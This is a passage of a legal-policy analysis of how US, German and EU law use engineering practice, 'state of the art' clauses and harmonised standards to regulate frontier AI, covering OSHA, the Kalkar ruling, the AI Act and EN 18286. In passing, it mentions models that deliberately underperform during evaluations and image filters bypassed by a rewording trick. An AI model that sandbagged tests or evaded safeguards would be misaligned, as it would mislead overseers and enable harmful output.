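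American constitutional law also limits the power that legislatures can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. The Court objected to giving some businesses power over others with opposing interests. Private bodies may still draft and advise if a public agency keeps control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telecommunications scheme in which a private company helped to calculate charges, because the federal agency made the final decision. Courts in several states have objected to state laws that adopt future editions of private codes. Those objections matter for frontier AI because the American statutes on it are state laws.

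A reference to good engineering practice avoids most of this difficulty because no document becomes binding merely through publication. A new edition is evidence of what engineers accept, and OSHA must prove its case at a hearing. But it is disputed when enforcing such a reference amounts to making a new rule. The judge who first heard BP-Husky thought that by insisting on 3%, OSHA was turning a flexible requirement into a fixed one without rulemaking. Attwood replied that OSHA could prove that a particular practice fell short, even if only one adequate practice remained. The majority decided the case on other grounds.

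OSHA is cautious about new editions too. If a committee publishes a stricter edition without making it retroactive, employers need not upgrade existing equipment, although they must still be able to show that it is safe. In 2015 Galassi also expected them to address the issues that the new edition raised, but the 2016 memorandum omits this. The Environmental Protection Agency has gone further in its parallel rule on chemical accidents. The version in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis* requires some plants' hazard analyses to cover safety gaps between the plant's design codes and the "most current version" of those codes, but this comparison does not oblige the plant to adopt the latest edition. Legislators could require the same of AI developers without giving a private committee power to change the law.

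### Whether frontier AI has a generally accepted practice

The 2015 memorandum pointed out that a practice has to be good engineering as well as recognised and generally accepted. An AI test would therefore not qualify if it missed dangerous capabilities, however widely it was used, or if only one laboratory used it, however good it was.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issued its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 after public consultation. The framework organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and suggests outcomes for each. It expressly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a frontier developer could follow all of it without establishing when a model is too dangerous to release. American lawmakers have adopted the framework more readily for AI in general than for frontier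 models. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that Texas gives firms a legal defence for following it. State bills on frontier models tend instead to refer to "industry-consensus best practices", the phrase in California's law, without specifying a document.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, was written by a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, with delegations from national standards bodies. It has the strongest claim to broad consensus, and its "shall" provisions make departures easy to identify. Those provisions cover how an organisation manages AI. It must have an AI policy, assess risks against criteria it sets itself, and carry out internal audits. Outside auditors can certify conformity, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate usefully shows that a company has a functioning management system, but the company could still be using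 weak tests for biological or cyber risks.

The Frontier Model Forum's documents deal with those risks directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on topics such as assessing dangerous capabilities and setting risk thresholds. The reports describe methods but leave each company to decide how much risk is too much. They resemble the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets, which OSHA accepts although they come from an industry body. But the properties of chlorine and bleach are better understood than those of frontier models. The Forum's members presumably accept its reports, but an outsider can infer little from that about whether independent experts do.

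The last candidate is what the developers' own frameworks have in common. Most of them identify a few catastrophic risks, provide for testing models against them, and set thresholds at which stronger safeguards apply. This comes closest to setting a level of safety, but each company defines its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

The frameworks also differ in which risks they cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. The law is divided too. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists harmful manipulation among the risks in the EU's code of practice but not among those in California's statute. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk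 system without comparable safeguards. If other developers adopted similar clauses, one release without those safeguards could lower generally accepted practice across the industry.

Some of the headings that companies' frameworks share may reflect legal or political pressure more than professional agreement. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks, and California now requires large developers to cover topics such as risk assessment, third parties and the security of model weights. Two companies can cover all of these topics and still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

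None of these documents gives a regulator a figure, like API's 3% limit for OSHA, that a company would have to explain departing from. Practice is more settled in some areas. Protecting model weights is mostly information security, which has established standards for access control and monitoring. Leading developers also commonly test models for dangerous capabilities before release, so a company that did no such testing would have trouble defending itself. On those two points, a regulator could probably enforce a rule that referred to generally accepted practice now, though whether a particular test was adequate would remain open to dispute.

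OSHA's approach to internal standards would not make up for the lack of recognised standards in frontier AI. A chemical company that writes its own standard for unusual equipment can draw on a large body of accepted engineering, and an inspector can use the same material to judge it. Frontier developers have much less to draw on. If an inspector can compare a developer's framework only with those of other developers, a practice will count as acceptable because developers agree on it.

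### Firms that define the practice that binds them

The chemical industry gives some grounds for suspicion. API wrote both the 3% limit and the exception that BP used. It then filed a brief in BP-Husky as an outside party, as did the other two associations that had sued over the 2015 memorandum. The same organisations thus helped decide what good practice was and how strictly OSHA could enforce it.

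Yet much of the evidence against BP also came from people who worked for the industry. OSHA took its figures for pressure loss from a $6 million review of the refinery's 1,800 relief valves that BP was paying for. The criticism of the 7% limit came from BP's consultant and one of its senior engineers. Witnesses for BP also explained that an existing valve with a loss between 3% and 5% might be better left alone, because shutting down and restarting a refinery unit is itself dangerous. OSHA's experts had wanted a fixed limit of 3% for all valves, so a regulator working without the industry might have written a worse rule.

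Frontier developers have a similar advantage in experience. They have run the largest training projects and seen how safeguards fail under attack, and some of what they know is unpublished. This is a good reason to have them draft practice documents, but a weak reason to treat their agreement as sufficient, because there are only a few of them and they compete closely. If three or four dropped a test because they found it too slow, that alone might mean the test was no longer generally accepted. They could also favour practices that new competitors cannot afford, a danger similar to the one that concerned the Supreme Court in the coal case.

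Two features of the American system would reduce these risks. Bodies that follow the national rules for consensus standards must have broadly representative committees. For frontier AI, these should include independent evaluators and security specialists as well as developers. OSHA also reserves the right to reject a published provision, and Galassi told inspectors to notify headquarters of documents that appeared to have become less protective. A regulator for frontier AI would need the same power. It would also need legal access to developers' test results, because without them it could seldom prove that an accepted industry practice was bad.

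## Clauses that require the state of the art

A rule that refers to recognised practice can require a better safety method only after the profession accepts it. A state-of-the-art clause can require it sooner, because firms must match the best methods available even if no standard describes them yet. German law distinguishes several degrees of this duty, which the Federal Constitutional Court set out in a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor.

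### The Kalkar reactor

Under Germany's Atomic Energy Act, authorities could license a nuclear plant only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In December 1972 they issued a first construction permit for a fast breeder, a type of reactor that produces plutonium, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm less than a mile away asked the courts to revoke it. A local court rejected his claim, but the appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

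The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) and compared three phrases that legislators can use to make the law follow technical progress.

The least demanding clause refers to "generally recognised rules of technology". An authority or court applying it only has to find out what most practitioners think. energie | wasser-praxis' *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in the magazine of Germany's gas and water standards body, adds that such rules must have proved themselves in practice or be expected to do so soon. They need not be in writing. As early as 1794, the criminal part of Prussia's legal code required builders to follow the recognised rules of their craft. The Constitutional Court saw that the drawback of relying on such rules is that the law lags behind new technology.

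A "state of the art" clause asks for an advanced method that leading experts believe will reliably achieve the law's goal. The method need not be generally recognized or confirmed in practice. It is harder to prove that a method meets this test, because an authority can no longer settle the matter by asking what most engineers do.

The Atomic Energy Act used the most demanding phrase, "the state of science and technology", which requires whatever precautions leading scientists and engineers consider necessary in light of the latest defensible research. Product liability law uses similar words in a defence for producers who could not have discovered a defect with the knowledge of the time.

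| | Generally recognised rules | State of the art | State of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The majority view of practitioners, and experience in use | The view of leading experts on advanced methods | Current research, and what leading scientists and engineers consider necessary |
| Distance from published standards | Small; standards usually describe these rules | Larger; a method can count before it is in general use | Largest; a new finding can count before anyone has turned it into a standard |
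| Who must follow the science | Mainly the profession; authorities look up its view | Firms, and the authorities and courts that judge them | The licence applicant and, above all, the licensing authority |
| Role of cost | One consideration among others | Partly secondary to the law's goal | None in averting danger; secondary in precaution |

The descriptions of cost come from energie | wasser-praxis, which also explains that legislators choose a level based on how dangerous an activity is and how well people can control it. The wording of actual statutes is less uniform, and the article mentions about forty variants of these phrases in German law.

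A published standard is still useful at the higher levels. BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion from Switzerland's environment office, identifies the same three types of clause in EU, German, Austrian and Swiss law. It notes that a technical standard often sets the minimum while it is in force, so the authority only has to establish what has changed since the standard was published.

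In Germany, private bodies mostly write the generally recognised rules, while public committees or authorities mostly write the rules for the two higher levels. One such committee, on the safety of work equipment, includes regulators, accident insurers, inspection bodies, scientists and industry, and can develop rules that are not yet common practice. Critics say these committees are less open than private standards bodies and give the public almost no chance to object to a draft. The criticism is fair, although the magazine that reports it belongs to a private standards body.

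### Why the court accepted open wording

The appeal court doubted that parliament could leave so much undecided. The Constitutional Court agreed that parliament had to make the essential decisions itself, but held that it had done so by permitting nuclear power, requiring a licence for each plant and setting the main conditions. The court said that how precise a law had to be depended on its subject. It thought rigid technical rules for reactors, if possible at all, would have made people less safe because they would have stayed the same while knowledge improved. It accepted some legal uncertainty where the alternative was an unworkable law or no law.

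The court took a similar view of residual risk. Authorities could license a reactor even though nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. But an accident had to be as unlikely as possible, and the worse its consequences would be, the less likely it had to be. The court left this assessment to the executive, which was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures.

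Judges have since been reluctant to redo that assessment. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a pleading in a lawsuit over another nuclear plant, quotes the rule that courts may not replace the executive's evaluation of a scientific dispute with their own. The rule goes back to a 1985 judgment of the Federal Administrative Court, which relied on Kalkar. The licensing authority therefore largely decides what "the state of science and technology" requires in practice.

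At Kalkar, the open wording applied to a licence, so the authority had to be satisfied before anyone could build the reactor. The AI Act does not require a licence to release a general-purpose AI model. The developer first decides what the state of the art requires, and an authority may disagree later, so the same vague wording gives a developer more freedom than it gave the reactor's builders.

### Two phrases in the AI Act

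Under Article 8 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI. This phrase mixes two levels of the German classification, in which a state-of-the-art clause does not require general acknowledgement. German categories do not determine what EU law means, but they help to interpret the words "generally acknowledged", which probably mean that a provider need not adopt a technique that only a few research groups have tried.

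The words "taking into account" weaken the duty further. The state of the art affects how a provider meets requirements elsewhere in the Act, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and this can help either the authority or the provider. If recruitment software ranked older applicants unfairly, an authority could point to a widely accepted test that would have revealed the problem. If no such test existed, the provider could argue that it had done all that the generally acknowledged state of the art allowed.

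A clause that refers to generally recognised rules also raises the question of whose recognition counts. In 2005, energie | wasser-praxis argued that EU law could not use such a clause because no generally recognised rules were common to all member states. AI has fewer national traditions to reconcile, but also less settled practice to recognise.

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The article does not require the state of the art to be "generally acknowledged", so a new method can presumably count before most developers accept it.

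But "standardised" can conflict with "state of the art", because standardising a test takes time and agreement, and better tests may exist by the time it is done. The newest test for a dangerous capability may be a few files of code that one research team wrote last month and nobody has standardised, while a protocol that a committee approved two years ago may be out of date.

### What the duty means without a standardised protocol

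For many of the most serious risks, no standards body has published a protocol. A provider would have only a weak argument that this leaves it with nothing to comply with, because the duty would then disappear for the risks that are newest and least understood. That reading also fits badly with the rest of Article 55, which lets providers rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist. The legislators evidently expected evaluations to take place before then.

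A protocol might also count as standardised if the developer fixes it in advance and applies it the same way to each model. An outsider could check this fairly easily, and results would be comparable across models. But a developer could meet this definition with a poor test.

One could also read the clause as requiring the best available method, in its standardised version where one exists. This reading keeps up with research but is much harder to enforce, because the authority has to know which method is best.

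The most sensible interpretation probably combines the last two. The developer would choose the strongest method it could find, write down the procedure before testing, and record enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. This gives "standardised" some meaning without making developers wait for a standards committee to act. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

### The definition in the code of practice

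The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk and leads to a similar result. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time.

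A few developers could lower best practice by dropping a slow test, but this would not change the state of the art if independent researchers still considered the test the strongest available.

Companies that sign the code promise to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models, working out how a model could cause harm, and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. Their evaluations must be sound as experiments, informative about behaviour outside the test, and reproducible. They must also draw out a model's full abilities, by a standard that does not depend on what other developers do. A company must get at least as much out of its model as the relevant criminals or other misusers could. If such people could retrain the model to remove its refusals, a test that only asks the unmodified model for dangerous instructions is inadequate, even if every competitor uses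 it.

The code calls for "appropriate" safeguards, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. According to the code's introductory principles, a company will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Few methods can conclusively rule out a risk from a frontier model, so this exception will probably be narrow in practice. Companies must also be able to justify their choice of method to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

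### Who decides where the forefront is

The definition does not include a way to settle disagreements about what counts as the state of the art. Suppose a university group publishes a new test for whether a model deliberately underperforms during evaluations, and a developer replies that the test gives too many false alarms. Neither the Act nor the code has a procedure for deciding whether the test is now part of the state of the art.

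*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), in which the think tank The Future Society summarises a memo it wrote with researchers at Oxford, proposes a procedure for deciding what counts as the state of the art. Anyone could submit a method to the AI Office with evidence such as peer review or independent reproduction. The Office, helped where necessary by a panel of scientists, would judge whether providers can use the method, whether its burden is proportionate to its effectiveness, and whether outsiders can check the claims made for it. The Office would then publish its conclusions in a register and restrict access to sensitive details.

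A register would remove much of the uncertainty for developers. It would also bring back some of the delay that a state-of-the-art clause is meant to avoid, since companies would be tempted to ignore a method until it appeared in the register. The AI Office could limit that delay by treating the register as a minimum, much as the Swiss legal opinion describes technical standards, and by stating that companies must still consider credible newer methods.

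Methods that only one company has pose a harder problem. A developer that invents a better safeguard raises the standard for itself, which gives it a reason to keep the invention secret. If it publishes the method, its competitors may have to adopt it too. The Future Society suggests that partial disclosure could be enough where full publication would make a safeguard easier to defeat. But competitors may be unable to copy a partly disclosed method, and it is then doubtful that the method is available to them.

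### When the best method is not good enough

The main objection to a state-of-the-art clause is that it compares methods with one another rather than with the danger, and all the available methods may be bad. Later evidence on misleading evaluations makes this a practical worry for frontier AI.

Imagine that the best test in the world for some dangerous capability detects it in six out of ten models that have it, and never raises a false alarm. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has the capability. It runs the test, which finds nothing. The chance that the model has the capability anyway is now

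(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

The developer has matched the state of the art and learned something useful. But 9% is far too high if the capability could help someone kill thousands of people, and a clause that required only the best test would let the developer release the model.

The German definition partly avoids this problem. According to energie | wasser-praxis, a method represents the state of the art only if leading experts think it appears sure to achieve the law's goal, so the best of several inadequate methods would not qualify. AI researchers, by contrast, call a model or method state of the art if it beats the others, whatever its score. The definition in the code is closer to this usage, since a method can be at the forefront of a young field and still fail most of the time.

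The natural remedy is to require a result as well as a method. The code partly does this, because a company may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for the limitations of its tests. The developer in the example would have to account for the remaining 9% and might need to restrict access to the model. However, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it decides how strict the required result is.

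### Intimate images as an example

Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) pairs the two more explicitly. The Omnibus bans AI systems whose purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also bans a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A recital explains a law without imposing duties, but it guides those who apply the ban.

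Under recital 12, safeguards count as adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards without significant technical modification. Possible measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering user requests and model outputs.

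For example, a provider might install the same filters as the market leaders, and users might soon discover that describing a person's clothes as "invisible" defeats the filters. The provider would have matched the state of the art, but it could not rely on the recital because its safeguards did not work well enough. If no better filter existed, it might have to remove the feature that edits photographs of real people.

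Suppose that a small company blocks nearly all such images with a method that nobody else uses. A strict reading of the recital might not cover this method, since it does not obviously align with what others do. But it would be perverse to penalise a provider for doing better than the state of the art, and the recital does not present meeting both conditions as the only way to show that safeguards are adequate. The company could still argue from its results.

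The phrase "sufficiently reduce" has no number attached, so people will dispute what it requires, but the disputes will at least be about something observable. A tester can try thousands of requests, count the prohibited images and repeat the test after the provider changes its filters. Nobody can do the same for a pandemic that a model might help to cause, because that harm would be rare, might come years after the model's release, and would depend on what people did with the model's advice.

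### Choosing a result that someone can check

A required result can also be too strict. A duty to demonstrate that a model would never contribute to a catastrophe would amount to a ban, as would an absolute duty of safety. A legislature that wants a ban should enact it openly. The Kalkar judges accepted some residual risk but required the probability of harm to be lower where the possible harm was greater. A regulator could apply the same principle to frontier AI, although it would still face the uncertainty about probabilities that weakens duties to do what is reasonably practicable.

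The law might do better to require intermediate results. For example, it could require that a skilled outside team with two weeks and full access to the public version of a model fail to obtain specified dangerous instructions from it, and that a similar team fail to copy the model's weights. These results are observable, and the developer would remain free to choose its methods. Passing would not prove that a model is safe, since a real attacker may have more time or skill than the testers. The regulator would have to make the tests harder as attackers improved, but a developer could not pass by showing that its competitors' safeguards were just as weak.

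## Presumption of conformity and the AI Act's harmonised standards

A developer that has to match the state of the art cannot be sure it has done so until an authority or a court agrees. EU product law offers more certainty, because a company can follow a published harmonised standard and leave it to the authorities to prove that this was not enough. The European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Since 1985, EU legislators have confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act extends this method to high-risk AI systems.

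### From a legal requirement to a presumption

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, so that someone can later work out what went wrong. The article leaves much of the detail open, such as the format of the records.

To get that detail, the Commission sends the standards bodies a request, which they may refuse. The current request for AI is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It asks CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including record-keeping, risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. Each standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard leaves out.

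JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, has drafted AI standards since 2021. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. They explain the Act to the committee's experts and point out passages that would later prevent a standard from being cited, but they do not write the standards.

Once the standard is finished, the Commission assesses whether it satisfies the request and the articles it claims to cover. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision citing the standard in the Official Journal, and that citation creates the presumption of conformity. Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, considers this one of the most widely misunderstood points in the system, because many people assume that a harmonised standard creates the presumption on its own.

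When an AI system follows a cited harmonised standard, public authorities have the burden of disproving conformity, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. If a bank's credit-scoring system keeps records as the standard prescribes, an authority that considers the records inadequate has to show why they fall short of Article 12.

The European Parliament or a member state can also challenge a citation by lodging a formal objection if it thinks that the cited standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to maintain, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal affects every company that relied on the standard, whereas when an authority rebuts the presumption in one case, this affects only the product concerned.

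### What the presumption leaves open

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet only the requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard on record-keeping does not protect the provider against a complaint about biased training data. If a standard covers only part of an article, the provider has to argue from the text of the Act that it complies with the rest.

Following a standard is not conclusive proof of compliance, even on the matters the standard covers. Suppose a standard for recruitment software calls for comparing error rates between men and women, and a provider does so and finds no difference. An authority might still discover that the software rejects most women over fifty. That would be evidence that the product breaches the Act, even though the provider followed the standard.

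Companies may also ignore the standard and show compliance in some other way, but for some products they must then pay for an outside assessment, however good their own method is. EU toy law lets a manufacturer assess its own toy if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must examine it. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union confirmed that a manufacturer can still assess its own toy when it adds a high-risk AI component, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the substitute described below, covering all the AI Act's requirements for the AI system.

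### Two judgments on the status of standards

Private committees write harmonised standards, and national standards bodies sell them. For a long time it was unclear whether these standards were law in any sense. In October 2016 the Court of Justice gave its first answer, in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14). An Irish builder had sued its supplier because stone laid under a youth centre in Dublin had swollen and damaged the building. The contract referred to the Irish version of a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret it.

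The Court held that they could, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. It relied on the legal effects of citation and on the Commission's control over how standards are developed, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. The Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the stone was of adequate quality under ordinary sales law. A company can therefore meet a harmonised standard and still lose a private lawsuit.

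If standards are part of the law, charging people to read them is hard to justify. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission now acknowledges this in its own decisions, including one on standards for medical devices (European Commission, 2024) and the current request for AI standards.

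The judgment did not make standards free in practice. Anyone may ask the Commission for a copy, but the standards bodies still sell theirs. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German body's catalogue page for a draft AI standard, lists a price of at least €173.40. The Court also did not rule on drafts or committee papers, which matter more to anyone who wants to influence a standard before it is finished.

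The first judgment gave the Commission a reason to check standards more carefully, since a defective one could now expose it to legal challenge. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission lists the changes it made: it revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for officials on when to cite a standard, and moved citations to the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. It also lists a handbook on standardisation, but the edition it refers to dates from October 2015, a year before the judgment.

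For the AI Act, the Commission has also begun assessing standards itself instead of relying on outside consultants. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from its digital department and its research centre reviewed all the existing drafts. Early review should lead to fewer rejections at the end, and it also makes the Commission less of an outsider when it judges the final text.

### Three years to the first citation

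The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. Work went slowly. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, observed in 2024 that agreeing on new projects and their scope had strained the committees' ability to make decisions. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays that September.

In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request, partly to align it with the Act as finally adopted. The new request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will have to extend or replace it if the work is not finished by then.

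The new request also limits what the committees can write by requiring standards to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission defines this as technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that people in the field accept as good practice, and adds that it need not include research "still in an experimental stage". This definition is sensible for a document that companies will rely on for years, but it means that standards will normally leave out a safety test from a recent research paper until the test is better established.

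By October 2025 the standards bodies were willing to depart from their usual procedure to speed up work on the standards. National bodies normally vote on a draft twice, first during the enquiry, when they also comment on it, and then in a formal vote on the final text. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts who were already active would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft could skip the formal vote if its enquiry was positive. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) adds that the standards bodies' boards had already put most unrelated AI proposals on hold.

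When the committee skips the vote, it also delays corrections, because experts will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A mistake that a national body pointed out could therefore remain in the published standard, and the Commission would have to catch it before citing the standard.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June, so the vote seems to have gone ahead. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Digital Policy Alert reports that its citation took effect on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Between July and October, a company could buy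 and follow the standard, but doing so gave it no presumption of conformity.

### What EN 18286 covers

A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to make sure it does what it has promised to do. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. It must include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents, and a clear allocation of responsibility among staff.

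CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the quality management standard as a way to demonstrate conformity with Article 17 in particular. Annex ZA, which maps the standard to the Act, sets the exact extent of that claim. Other standards cover most of the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, which are in Articles 9 to 15 and include risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Technical documentation under Article 11 is a partial exception. It has no standard of its own, so the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover it in other standards, particularly the quality management standard.

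CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a statement from the European consumer organisation ANEC welcoming the standard for addressing risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The standard addresses these as matters of company procedure, so it gives a provider less than that list may suggest. For example, a hospital supplier might have an excellent procedure for checking data and still train its diagnostic system on scans from only one type of machine. The procedure would count under Article 17, but the unsuitable data could breach Article 10.

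A developer certified to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as Anthropic is, gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act from that certificate. The Commission considers that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

### A gap in Article 40

The presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) of the AI Act may not cover quality management. For high-risk systems, whoever follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17, which covers quality management, is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers.

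On a literal reading, then, citing EN 18286 creates no presumption of conformity with the article the standard was written to support. The preamble to the Commission's 2025 request likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, yet the request asks for a standard on Article 17. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 40 in July 2026 but left paragraph 1 unchanged.

The words that the European Union added to paragraph 2 support the opposite reading. They direct the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and other product laws, to help companies with compliance and "presumption of conformity" under Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III. The legislators evidently believed a standard could create a presumption of conformity with Section 3. It would also be odd for the Commission to assess and cite a standard if the citation had no legal effect.

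A court would probably try to give the citation some effect, but a provider cannot count on that. The practical difference may be modest, because following EN 18286 would be strong evidence even without a presumption, and an authority will find it awkward to argue that a quality system is inadequate when the Commission has approved the standard it follows. But this legal route is meant to let a company know its position in advance, and legislators could restore that certainty by adding Section 3 to Article 40(1).

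### A risk standard without a level of risk

The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, matters most for safety and is further behind. The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July, while DIN's public consultation runs from September to 11 November. After that, the committee has to deal with the outcome, publish a final text and wait for the Commission's assessment. The draft also depends on an unfinished standard for record-keeping, transparency and human oversight.

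Its method comes from product safety. A provider identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, tests the result and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider keeps collecting information after the product is on sale. Providers must do all this for risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and an annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with rights.

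The central question of how much risk is acceptable remains open. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Article 9 of the Act does not specify them either, so the committee has passed on to providers a decision that the legislators had left to a standard.

There is a reasonable case for letting providers decide what level of risk is acceptable. The same standard has to cover exam-marking software and systems that help to control a power grid, and no single figure would suit both. A standard can still improve a provider's decisions by requiring it to write down and explain its criteria. Medical device makers have worked for years under a risk-management standard that also leaves the acceptable level to them.

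But medical devices have decades of incident data and many specialised standards that do contain limits. For AI, a presumption based on prEN 18228 would mostly show that a provider had followed a careful process. If the provider set lenient criteria and met them, an authority would have to prove that they were too lenient under an Act whose only threshold is "acceptable". The Commission could reduce this problem when it assesses the final text, for example by restricting the citation to exclude the provider's choice of criteria.

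### When the standards are late

In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for providers of high-risk systems. For systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the preamble, the EU gives the delay in standards as a main reason, alongside delays in other guidance and in setting up national authorities.

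Articles 9 to 15 are complete legal provisions, so a company can comply with them directly, without the standards. But the legislators thought it too costly to apply them without the supporting documents, so a delay in a private committee postponed the duties by 16 months for the first group of systems and 12 months for the second. None of the other legal routes makes the law depend on standards in quite this way. A British employer, for example, has to do what is reasonably practicable whether or not anyone has published a standard.

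The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again. However, many systems will be exempt for longer. A system lawfully on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new units of the same model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

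Under Article 41, the Commission can write and adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard. It may do so only if no suitable standard has been cited and none is likely to be within a reasonable time. Following common specifications creates the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. A provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which is stricter than anything Article 40 requires of a company that does not follow a harmonised standard. When the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the parts of the common specifications that the standard covers.

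The missed deadlines seem to satisfy one of these conditions for high-risk systems. The legislators still chose to wait, and their preamble lists common specifications among the things that were late. Their choice is understandable, because the Commission would have had to find its own experts for ten technical areas in which several hundred others were struggling to agree. The Commission's power to adopt common specifications is probably more useful as a threat, or for filling one urgent gap, than for replacing the whole system of harmonised standards.

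A provider now faces several kinds of document with different legal effects.

| Document | Effect of following it | Position of a provider that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers | It must show compliance in another way, and for some products must use an outside assessor |
| Harmonised standard not yet cited | Evidence of good practice | It must show compliance in another way |
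| Common specifications under Article 41 | Presumption of conformity for the requirements they cover | It must justify that its solution is at least equivalent |
| International standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence of good practice | It must show compliance in another way |

### Who sits on the committee

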